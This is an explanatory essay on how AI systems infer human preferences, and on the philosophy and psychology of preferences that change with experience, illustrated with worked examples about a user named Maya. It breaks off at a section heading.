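# Learning human objectives when human preferences change with experience

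## What does it mean for a machine to learn what a person wants?

An AI system that acts for someone needs an objective, a statement of what it should achieve for that person. A designer can write the objective down, or the system can estimate it from evidence about the person, mostly their choices. Researchers call the second approach preference learning. It fits a model of what someone prefers to their choices, comparisons or ratings. The methods come from economics, statistics and robotics, and engineers now use them in products such as route planners and chatbots. Most of them make the simplifying assumption that the person's wants stay the same and that the person already knows what they are. But people sometimes try something new and discover that they like it, or come to like it after doing it for a year. It is less settled what a system can learn about a person's objective in these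 cases, and what it should do with what it learns.

Maya asks a software assistant to plan her free evenings. She likes the cinema and goes often, but she has never tried rock climbing. If the assistant searched five years of her calendar and found no climbing, that would be very weak evidence about whether she would enjoy it.

### States, actions and rewards

Before a program can estimate what Maya wants, someone has to decide what form the answer should take. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, builds it from five parts. The state describes the situation at the moment of choosing, and the actions are the options open in that state. A transition rule gives the probability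 of each next state based only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The reward function gives each state and action a number for how good it is for the person. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action.

In a version small enough to work by hand, Maya has two free evenings, and we ignore discounting. Each evening she is either rested or tired, and she can see an early film or a late one. When she is rested, the early film is worth 2 to her and the late film 3. When she is tired, she dozes through either, so both are worth 0. An early film leaves her rested for the next evening, while a late one leaves her tired three times out of four. If a rested Maya sees the late film first, she gets 3 that evening and has a one-in-four chance of another 3 the next, for an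 expected total of 3.75. If she sees the early film first, she gets 2 that evening and a certain 3 from the late film the next, for a total of 5.

So the best policy begins with the early film, although the late film has the higher reward that night. Researchers write such a total as *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* plus the reward the person can expect afterwards if they keep choosing well. An observer who saw Maya pick the early film and concluded that she likes early films better would infer a reward function that ranks the two films in the wrong order.

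### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can observe Maya's reward function directly, and she could not state it herself. She can write down a goal, such as "fun evenings, nothing expensive", which a designer then turns into a reward function. This written function is called the proxy reward, and it may differ from the true reward, which would capture what she wants. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that anyone on the street would ask a self-driving car for "collision avoidance", but that people have a bunch of other preferences too. Very safe cars drive slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, therefore treats the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward.

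A person can also demonstrate what they want. This helps with tasks that are easy to do but hard to describe, though a single demonstration usually fits several goals. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin that watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but a few more demonstrations resolved the ambiguity.

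The system can also offer a person two options and ask which is better. Developers of language models rely heavily on these pairwise comparisons because they are simple to collect and work well with statistical models of choice. But people still make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

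By far the most plentiful evidence of what people want is their everyday behaviour, which isn't intended to teach a machine. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer how people weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing a route. The fitted reward function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

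The assistant could use all of this for the cinema. But Maya has never climbed, so every wish, answer and choice it can collect about climbing is made without experience of it.

### Two models of choice

To get from choices to a reward function, the system needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. People do not pick their best option every time, so the standard assumption is that they pick better options more often. In the Boltzmann model the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

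$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls β the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the option with the highest value approaches 1. On Maya's first evening, the early film has a value of 5 and the late film 3.75. She chooses the early film 78 per cent of the time if β = 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if β = 4.

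The assistant can also work backwards from Maya's choices to her reward function. Suppose it has two candidates. In the first, the one above, tiredness spoils any film. In the second, she enjoys films just as much when she is tired, so a late film tonight and another tomorrow are worth 6, against 5 for starting early. Under the second candidate, with β = 1, she would start with the early film only 27 per cent of the time. If the assistant began with even odds and she picks the early film, the probability of the first candidate rises to 74 per cent. After three such first evenings, it is 96 per cent. Researchers call this method Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and Rawat and Rust trace it to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. It assigns a probability to each possible reward function, then raises or lowers it according to how well that function predicts what the person did.

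The Bradley-Terry model does the same job for comparisons. It gives each option *i* a score *r*, and only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_i - r_j))}$$

If an evening at the cinema scores 2 for Maya and a concert 0.5, she should prefer the cinema in about 82 comparisons out of 100. From that rate we can infer the gap of about 1.5 between the scores, but not the scores themselves, because adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading a fitted score as an absolute utility. With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry formulas are the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the Boltzmann model to comparisons, written reward functions and even remarks in ordinary language, so one model can handle nearly every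 kind of evidence.

Both models are crude because they treat mistakes as random scatter around the best option, whereas people also err systematically. The wording of a choice sways them, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Bradley-Terry's assumptions, including that preferences never run in a circle, that a single number can express them, and that each comparison is independent of the others. It notes that real data often break these assumptions.

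### How the problem entered AI research

Economists began estimating preferences from sequences of choices in the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In AI, Stuart Russell took up the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error.

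The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A function that assigns zero reward to everything, for example, fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested picking the function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but this does not show that the function is the right one. The ambiguity does little harm while conditions stay the same, but becomes a problem when they change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function, estimated from city traffic, works in the city but fails on rural roads.

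Much of this work aimed to copy skilled behaviour, but Russell told Quanta Magazine that in 2014 he came to think the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience, and wondered how machines could know what that was. Inverse reinforcement learning looked like part of an answer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recast it as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell extended this into a general proposal. He argued that because people cannot reliably give a machine the right fixed objective, it should be uncertain about what they want and learn it from their behaviour. In his view, this uncertainty would lead the machine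 to ask permission, accept correction and allow people to switch it off.

A hotel booking shows why uncertainty should have this effect. A robot estimates that an expensive room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its user, Harriet, with an average of +10. If it books the room without asking, she gains 10 on average. If it asks first, she can refuse the room when she would dislike it, which raises her average gain to 18 if every value in the range is equally likely. The calculation assumes that Harriet knows whether she would like the room. But when Maya is asked about an evening's climbing, her answer is partly a guess. Russell acknowledges that people are uncertain about their own objectives, and he counts changing preferences as one of the two major challenges for his approach.

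### One reward function, and four ways to seem to change one's mind

In their usual form, both choice models assume a single reward function that stays the same throughout the data. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the standard problem as inferring one function *R* from one stationary policy, meaning one that does not change over time. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) find that the same assumption is central to preference learning generally.

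A model that assumes fixed preferences ignores the order of a person's choices. To score a candidate reward function, a program multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded choices, and the product is the same in any order. Suppose Maya can choose between the cinema and the climbing wall every evening, and she spends ten evenings at the cinema and then ten at the wall. A model with one fixed reward for each activity cannot distinguish this from the same twenty choices in a shuffled order. The best fit gives both activities equal rewards, so the model predicts a 50% chance of each on evening twenty-one, while most people would expect her to go climbing.

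A fixed reward function allows behaviour to vary, since it can assign different rewards depending on whether Maya is rested or tired. A modeller could also include "has climbed before" in the state, so that one function covers her both before and after her first climb. This is mathematically valid, but it is not much help on the day she asks for a plan, because the assistant has not seen any choices she makes after climbing and so has no data to fit the function for that state.

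Suppose Maya always chooses the cinema over climbing in spring, but by autumn she climbs on most of her free evenings. At least four different things could explain the change.

| Explanation | What moved in the model | Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| New circumstances | The state or the options; the reward function stayed put | Her cinema closed for repairs |
| Taste discovery | Her estimate of how much she likes climbing; the liking itself stayed put | She would have enjoyed it all along, and found out at her first session |
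| Taste change | The reward function | The first sessions bored her, and months of practice gave her a liking she did not have before |
| Noise | Nothing lasting; only the random part of choice | A few odd evenings fell together |

Noise is the easiest to quantify. If the cinema is worth 1 more to Maya than climbing and β = 1, she will pick climbing on 27 per cent of evenings. If the evenings are independent, there is about a 2 per cent chance that she picks climbing three times in a row, and almost no chance that she picks it every time for a whole autumn.

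The categories in the table can be hard to separate. If Maya climbs because her friends do, their company counts as a circumstance if the modeller has recorded it in the state. Otherwise, its effect may look like a change of taste. Noise can also be hard to distinguish from circumstance. Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat the random part of a choice as something the person is aware of but the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a message from a friend, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats it as error. On the economists' view, much of the noise is unrecorded circumstance.

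The assistant should still try to work out which explanation holds, because each calls for a different plan. If the cinema closed, Maya will probably want films again when it reopens. If she just had a few odd evenings, the assistant should leave the plan unchanged. If she discovered a liking for climbing that she had all along, her choices in spring were guesses about climbing and deserve little weight. If her taste changed, those choices were accurate at the time but are now out of date. Chan and colleagues give an example of the mistake that comes from ignoring discovery. Someone reorganising a desk tries one layout after another to see what works, and a robot that assumes the most frequent layout is the favourite infers the wrong preference.

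## Why might a person be unable to foresee what they will come to want?

If the assistant asks Maya whether she would enjoy climbing, she can only guess, but she can find out by trying it for an evening. She can't try out parenthood this way, and people who have children often find that they now care about different things. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that we cannot make choices like this the way most of us think we should, by imagining each possible future and picking the one we would like best.

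*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of that book, starts with an invented case in which you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they cannot explain why to a human. You do not know what a vampire's life is like, so you cannot compare it with your own. You also have a reason to discount your friends' enthusiasm, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

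In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and they could not have learned this any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or their sense of who they are. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. Her real-life examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating.

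A taste discovery and a taste change can each happen without the other. Someone who tries durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia, for the first time makes a taste discovery. She learns what it tastes like, but will probably want the same things from life afterwards. A former smoker who starts again goes through a taste change. She learns nothing new about smoking, but within weeks she may want cigarettes far more than she does today.

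### The missing number

Philosophers and economists usually describe a rational choice as a calculation. You list the outcomes that could follow from each option *a*, give each outcome *o* a utility *U*, meaning a number for how good it would be for you, and weight that number by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The rational option is the one with the highest expected utility. Maya chose between the early and the late film this way.

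In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul applies the method to a choice of breakfast in Thailand. You can have ripe pineapple, which you like, or ripe durian, which you have never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits and others find it repulsive. One description compares it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, but you cannot learn the taste from that comparison. So you have a utility for the pineapple but, Paul argues, none for the durian, and you cannot calculate which to choose.

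At breakfast this hardly matters, since you can order the durian for the fun of it. With a first child it matters a great deal. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. Someone deciding whether to have a first child usually chooses, at least in part, on what being a parent would be like for her.
2. She cannot know what it would be like until she is a parent.
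3. Because she does not know what it would be like, she cannot say how good it would be for her, so *U* is missing for the outcome she cares about most.
4. Without that number she cannot compare expected utilities. If she chooses on what parenthood would be like, her choice is therefore not rational, whether she has the child or not.

L. A. Paul thinks that babysitting or spending time with nieces does not show a person what being a parent would be like. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion that included the psychologist Paul Bloom, she explained that parents are transformed by their attachment to their child, which depends partly on what that particular child is like.

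The conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Paul and Healy (2013), in *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*, accept that someone can decide rationally if her only reason is to pass on her genes, or to avoid adding to the world's population. They also consider a more cautious rule, under which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If bitterly regretting a child is worse than anything that could happen without one, this rule requires everyone who follows it to stay childless, even someone who believes she would love to have a baby. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that Paul's argument counts only against using expected utility to work out or justify what to do, not against the consistency rules at the base of decision theory, such as the rule that preferences should not run in a circle.

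### Filling the gap from other people's experience

Critics mostly dispute the third step. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a person can know how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Few of us have been tortured or spent a year in solitary confinement, but we know enough to avoid both.

A good example is the Mystery Closet, a fairground attraction that gives visitors an experience almost none of them have had before. Entry is free, and all of its thousands of past visitors say they greatly valued it. A newcomer doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she went in.

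People can also learn about an experience by watching others have it. A lifelong teetotaller can see that a laughing, affectionate drunk is having a good time. New experiences also usually resemble old ones in some respect. Someone who has hated every intensely salty, savoury food she has tried can expect to dislike Vegemite. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the messy parts, has some idea of how he would like being a father.

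Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Anyone who accepts a first date has some small chance of ending up a parent. If they can't assign a utility to parenthood, they can't work out the expected utility of the date, or of almost anything else they might do.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls the general form of this reply the Fine-Graining Response. It treats the unknown utility as one more thing to be uncertain about, so that a person spreads her probabilities over the values *u* it might have:

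$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \sum_{u} P(u \mid o)\, u$$

Suppose the pineapple is worth 6 to you, and the durian is worth 10 if you like it and 0 if you don't. Suppose also that you have no reason to think your tastes are unusual. If half of first-time tasters like durian, its expected utility is 5, so the pineapple is the better choice. If seven in ten like it, its expected utility is 7, so the durian is better. You can make this choice without knowing how durian tastes. The assistant did much the same with Maya's films when it gave a probability to each of two reward functions without knowing which was hers.

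### Unknowable, or only hard to predict?

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul concedes that a visitor can rationally rely on what others say about the Mystery Closet. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) goes further and writes that expert advice "solves the value gap problem", since it gives people information about values that they cannot get for themselves. So the utility of a new experience can in principle be known if other people have had the experience and can report on it.

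She still disputes how far such reports apply to one particular person. Everyone loves the Mystery Closet, but parents disagree about parenthood, and a childless person cannot easily tell which parents she resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a sharper version of this worry from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not put her own chances of a miraculous experience at 50 per cent. Nobody is sure which traits divide parents in this way, so a prospective parent cannot rule out that she belongs to a group for which the overall figure is badly wrong.

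The reports may also be skewed. Paul and Healy note that a mother who says she is happier than she would have been without her child may no longer be able to imagine life without the child. They cite survey evidence that parents with children at home are less happy than people without children, but object that this doesn't settle the question for any one person, who might be among those who find parenthood fulfilling. That objection is weaker than the others, because the chance of being an exception does not make it irrational to go by the odds.

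It is hard to apply mixed evidence to one person, but this difficulty is not limited to new experiences. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely it is that the next object is toothpaste. Knowing exactly what toothpaste is like doesn't help. Some philosophers think you should respond to such evidence with a range of probabilities. If all you can say about durian is that your chance of liking it is between 40 and 80 per cent, its expected utility is between 4 and 8. The pineapple's 6 falls inside that range, so the calculation doesn't settle which fruit to choose. Better data about people like you would narrow the range and might settle it.

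The range of transformative experiences depends on who is choosing. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that Harman might then already have known what it is like, so becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. This reply preserves the claim that nobody can know a transformative experience in advance. But if an experience stops counting as transformative whenever someone could foresee it, the claim is true by definition, and we still have to ask how many of the people facing a given choice cannot foresee what the experience will be like.

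The hardest cases are probably those in which a person gains or loses a sense. A man deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives some access to sound, has never experienced anything like hearing. He can still ask people who have had the operation. Prediction becomes close to impossible only if an experience is unlike anything the person has known and nobody else has had it. For most of life's large choices, including parenthood, the evidence supports the more modest claim that it is hard to predict how much a particular person will like the result. Psychologists and economists have measured how badly people do at such predictions.

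Paul has another reason for thinking that statistics are not enough, which Pettigrew calls the Authenticity Reply. She imagines Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable but has one because she has learned that it would maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre because Anne ignores her own preferences in favour of outside evidence. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because they think Anne is still trying to satisfy her own preferences and has only changed her mind about what would satisfy them.

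In her 2019 reply, Paul explains why people might still want more than a forecast. An adult blind from birth who gains sight will probably get around less well than before, because the skills he has built over a lifetime do not carry over, and his relationships with his family will change too. Someone can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still won't know what he is giving all this up for. That is a good reason to want the knowledge, but it doesn't show that he would be irrational to choose without it.

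### A standard that moves

So far the question has been how well a person can predict her own reaction. Suppose she could predict it perfectly. Paul describes someone who loves her life without children, thinks of herself as child-free and has no wish for that to change. All the research, and everyone she asks, agrees that once she had a child she would think parenthood by far the better life. We can put invented numbers on her position:

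| | By her preferences now | By her preferences as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay child-free | 8 | 4 |
| Have a child | 3 | 9 |

She cannot decide from the table, even though nothing in it is uncertain. She should stay as she is according to her present preferences, but have the child according to the ones she would acquire. Whichever she does, she will afterwards think she chose well. The formula for expected utility uses only one utility function, *U*, and in its standard form that is the person's current one.

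As with Maya's scores for the cinema and the concert, only the gaps between numbers in the same column matter, so we can't conclude that the 9 in one column is better than the 8 in the other. Comparing them would require a common scale, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can supply one.

Testimony also stops being a useful guide here. Paul observes that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very content, which is no reason to have one. Their reports could be accurate, but the operation produced the contentment by changing the person who judges, and so does becoming a vampire. The vampire story seems to get much of its force from this change, and comparatively little from our not knowing what blood tastes like.

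In a reply to the philosopher Krister Bykvist, Paul argues that the two problems cannot be separated in life-defining cases, because a person's preferences change through what the experience teaches her. This is a plausible account of how parents change, but the problems still need different remedies. Better evidence helps someone who cannot predict her reaction, but not someone who can predict it and does not know whether to go by her present or future preferences. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) also lists the two problems separately.

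Dougherty and colleagues accept that changing preferences are a difficulty for decision theory but deny that the difficulty is new, because philosophers had long argued over whether a desire someone will have later gives her a reason to act now. They are right, but that does not make the difficulty any smaller. The replies to Paul weaken the other of her two problems but not this one. Pettigrew has since proposed a way to weigh the preferences of past, present and future selves against one another.

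### How people might choose anyway

Paul proposes that a woman deciding whether to have a child ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, with whatever joy and suffering that brings, rather than whether she would enjoy it. She can answer that question now. If she says no, she is choosing to remain the person she is, and Paul insists that she has not failed to see what is good for her, even if she would have been happier as a mother.

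Bykvist's review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that giving discovery a value of its own gives the chooser something to weigh against the life she already has. This is less useful to someone torn between two unknown lives, such as emigrating and having a child, because both offer a discovery. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this approach also leaves out moral reasons and the commitments that already make up a person's identity. Curiosity is a fine reason to order durian, but it seems wrong as the main reason for having a child, since the child's life is also at stake.

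Before Paul, Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached a more sceptical view in her 2006 essay *Big Decisions*. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies, and suggested that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions. A big decision, in her sense, changes the core of a person's beliefs and desires and cannot be taken back. Because it changes the standards by which the person would judge it, Ullmann-Margalit thought no one could make it rationally, in the sense of picking the best option. People could still approach it reasonably by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way out. For instance, a couple might live together before they marry.

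This is sensible advice, though small steps can change a person too. In *Opting* (1984–85), Ullmann-Margalit contrasted deliberately making a big decision with converting, a sudden change of outlook, and with drifting, in which someone ends up with a different life without ever facing the decision as a whole. Love often develops through drifting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no single coffee or dinner transforms anybody, yet after decades two people share a bond that neither could have imagined at the start. If Maya's taste really did change, she may have drifted as well, by agreeing to one more evening at the wall each time and never deciding to become a climber. It was easy to foresee each step but not their combined effect. A couple who live together for two years before deciding whether to marry will decide with preferences that those two years have helped to form.

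Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to change what they value, rather than drifting into the change. An aspirant works towards valuing something that she does not yet fully understand. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur, for example, cannot at first taste what connoisseurs taste, so she cannot give their reasons for drinking good wine. Callard argues that she still has reasons, which Callard calls proleptic. They are provisional and rest on what Callard describes as an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of the good in question. As the aspirant learns, she replaces them with better ones.

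Callard's main objection to Paul's proposal is that a wish for discovery as such gives no reason to prefer one discovery to another. The wine student wants one particular revelation, and she has a rough idea of why. Callard also thinks parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking, reading and asking questions about it before they decide, and by then they have already begun to change.

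If Callard is right, some people can foresee in outline what they will come to want, because they are trying to want it. They may still be wrong about the details or give up halfway, and her account is of little help to someone whose life changes without her seeking it, through an accident or an unplanned pregnancy. It also describes behaviour that Maya's assistant would have trouble interpreting. Every week, the wine student orders glasses she does not much enjoy. A model that infers only her present tastes has to treat this as evidence either that she likes the wine or that she keeps making mistakes, when in fact she orders it because she hopes to acquire a taste for it.

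## How much do preferences change, and how well do people predict it?

If people could tell how an experience would change their tastes, the assistant could ask Maya whether she would come to like climbing. Even wrong answers would be useful if people tended to err in the same direction, because the assistant could correct for the error. Economists and psychologists have tried for decades to measure this error, and most find that people underestimate how much their tastes will change. The size of the error is harder to determine, because part of the measured error comes from how researchers ask the question and from random variation in the answers.

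### Projection bias

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) argues that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. For example, a hungry diner knows she will be less hungry by the end of the meal but still orders too much. The paper calls this projection bias because people project their present tastes onto the future.

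In their model, *u*(*c*, *s*) is how much a person enjoys *c* when she is in state *s*. The state can be anything that affects her tastes, such as hunger, an addiction or a year of practice. Someone who is now in state *s′* and tries to predict her enjoyment in a future state *s* arrives at a weighted mix of the two:

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does today.

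Suppose an evening at the climbing wall is worth −1 to Maya as a nervous beginner but would be worth 5 after six months of practice, while the cinema is always worth 3. With α = 0.4, she predicts that climbing will be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6 to her in six months. She correctly predicts that she will come to enjoy climbing, but she still expects to prefer the cinema, so she never starts.

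An assistant that knew α could undo the bias. It would take her prediction of 2.6, remove the part that comes from her present taste to get 3, and divide by 0.6 to recover the true value of 5. An experiment that Read and van Leeuwen published in 1998 gives a rough estimate of α. They asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times. The table shows the share who picked an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

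| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating 78 and 26 per cent as the true preferences of hungry and full workers, since the workers who gave those figures chose in the same state in which they would eat. If hungry workers who were going to be full had predicted their tastes correctly, they would have picked the unhealthy snack 26 per cent of the time. They picked it 42 per cent of the time, which is 16 of the 52 points from 26 to 78, their present taste, so α is about 0.3. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for full workers who were going to be hungry. These estimates are only approximate because they treat percentages as if they were utilities. They also may not apply to climbing, because a person can be better at predicting the effects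 of thirst than those of addiction.

Hunger is a circumstance, in the terms used earlier, and not a taste change. Everyone has been hungry thousands of times, yet people still misjudge its effects. They seem likely to do worse with changes they have never been through, but the snack experiment does not measure that.

Snacks are also cheap, whereas *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) looked for the bias in real purchases of cold-weather items from a catalogue. A customer who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it on an ordinary one, and then send it back. The paper estimated that an item ordered on a day 30°F (about 17°C) colder was 3.95 per cent more likely to be returned.

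This could have causes other than projection bias. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket sales at an outdoor cinema, point out that people may also extrapolate from today's weather to later weather, or that current conditions may make some options more salient. A cold day could raise returns in any of these ways. The catalogue data are good evidence that present conditions sway decisions about the future too much, but weaker evidence that people mispredict their own tastes.

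### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists study a related skill, predicting how one will feel, which they call affective forecasting. Their best-known finding is the impact bias: people expect events to affect them more than the events do. This looks like the opposite of projection bias. For example, people who were not patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

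The two errors may have the same cause. Patients get used to dialysis, and a healthy person underestimates how much she would too, because she judges it by how she would feel about it today. In the formula, *s* is being accustomed to dialysis and *s′* is not being accustomed to it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which healthy people's predictions moved closer to the patients' ratings after researchers prompted them to think about adaptation.

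Patients and healthy people might use the scale differently. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel partly avoided this problem by following the same people, who were waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received a transplant reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who had not received one reported a higher quality of life than predicted. Noise may be an exception to the general pattern. People expect to get used to it, but some studies find that it irritates them more over time.

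In *Accuracy and artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that part of the impact bias came from how researchers asked their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and predict how happy they will feel in general some days later. After the election, they report how happy they feel in general, but this second question doesn't mention the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that many participants took the first question to be about how they would feel when thinking about the result.

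Researchers tested how accurately people predict their feelings with 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about the result. One to three days after the vote, the researchers asked some students about their general happiness and others about their happiness with the result. In this study and a similar one about exam grades, students accurately predicted their feelings about the event. They overestimated their feelings only when both the prediction and the later report were about how they felt in general, and a clearer question reduced that error.

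Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected mainly to Levine and colleagues' review of earlier research, which they thought had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues had found almost no overestimation in the seven studies where people reported their feelings about a specific event straight after it, with an average effect of −0.01 standard deviations. Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation for the same studies gave 0.50.

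In their reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues reported a new experiment. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33. Those who first answered other questions about the article averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

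Levine and colleagues treat the first gap as no bias because it was not statistically significant. But the gap is in the usual direction, and with just over 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small bias. The experiment does show that a feeling fades quickly once people turn to something else. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. So Maya can probably tell the assistant more accurately how she would feel halfway up the wall than how much happier climbing would make her overall.

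### The end of history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They compared the predictions of, say, 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, since both cover the same decade of life. At every age they could analyse, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The researchers recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and over 80 per cent of those in the main studies were women.

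One of the studies, on preferences, asked 7,130 people for their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and the name of their best friend. Some participants said whether each answer had been different ten years earlier, and others predicted whether it would be different ten years later. Again, the predicted change was smaller than the reported change.

In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some named their favourite band and said how much they would pay today for a ticket to see it in ten years. They offered $129 on average. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and offered an average of $80 to see it the following week. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for chances to indulge their present tastes.

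Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, considered this comparison unfair. Someone looking back may have disliked the band's later albums or already seen the band many times, while someone looking ahead can still hope for better albums. His more serious objection was that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed anyone over time, so the people looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed.

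Quoidbach and colleagues tried to address this using MIDUS, a long-running American survey that measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. The two measurements agreed at 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the study's own sample, present and remembered personality agreed at almost the same level, 0.51, but present and predicted personality agreed at 0.65. This suggests that the error was in the predictions, but the evidence is indirect because MIDUS used a different personality questionnaire and different people.

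The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem, which David Berreby reported on the website Big Think. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing in ten years. Her best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one changes is 83 per cent, and on average 1.5 of them will. If she gives her best guess for all five, the researchers will record her as predicting no change, even though she may fully expect something to change.

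Data in the supplement to the 2013 paper support Ellenberg's objection. Participants answered on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and the researchers reduced the answers to same or different. When they used all four points, which allowed people to express doubt, the estimated effect fell from 0.19 to 0.06 but remained statistically significant. His objection therefore probably explains much of the result for preferences, but not all of it. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change. This question doesn't require people to guess particular changes, and they still predicted less change than people ten years older reported.

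### Following the same people

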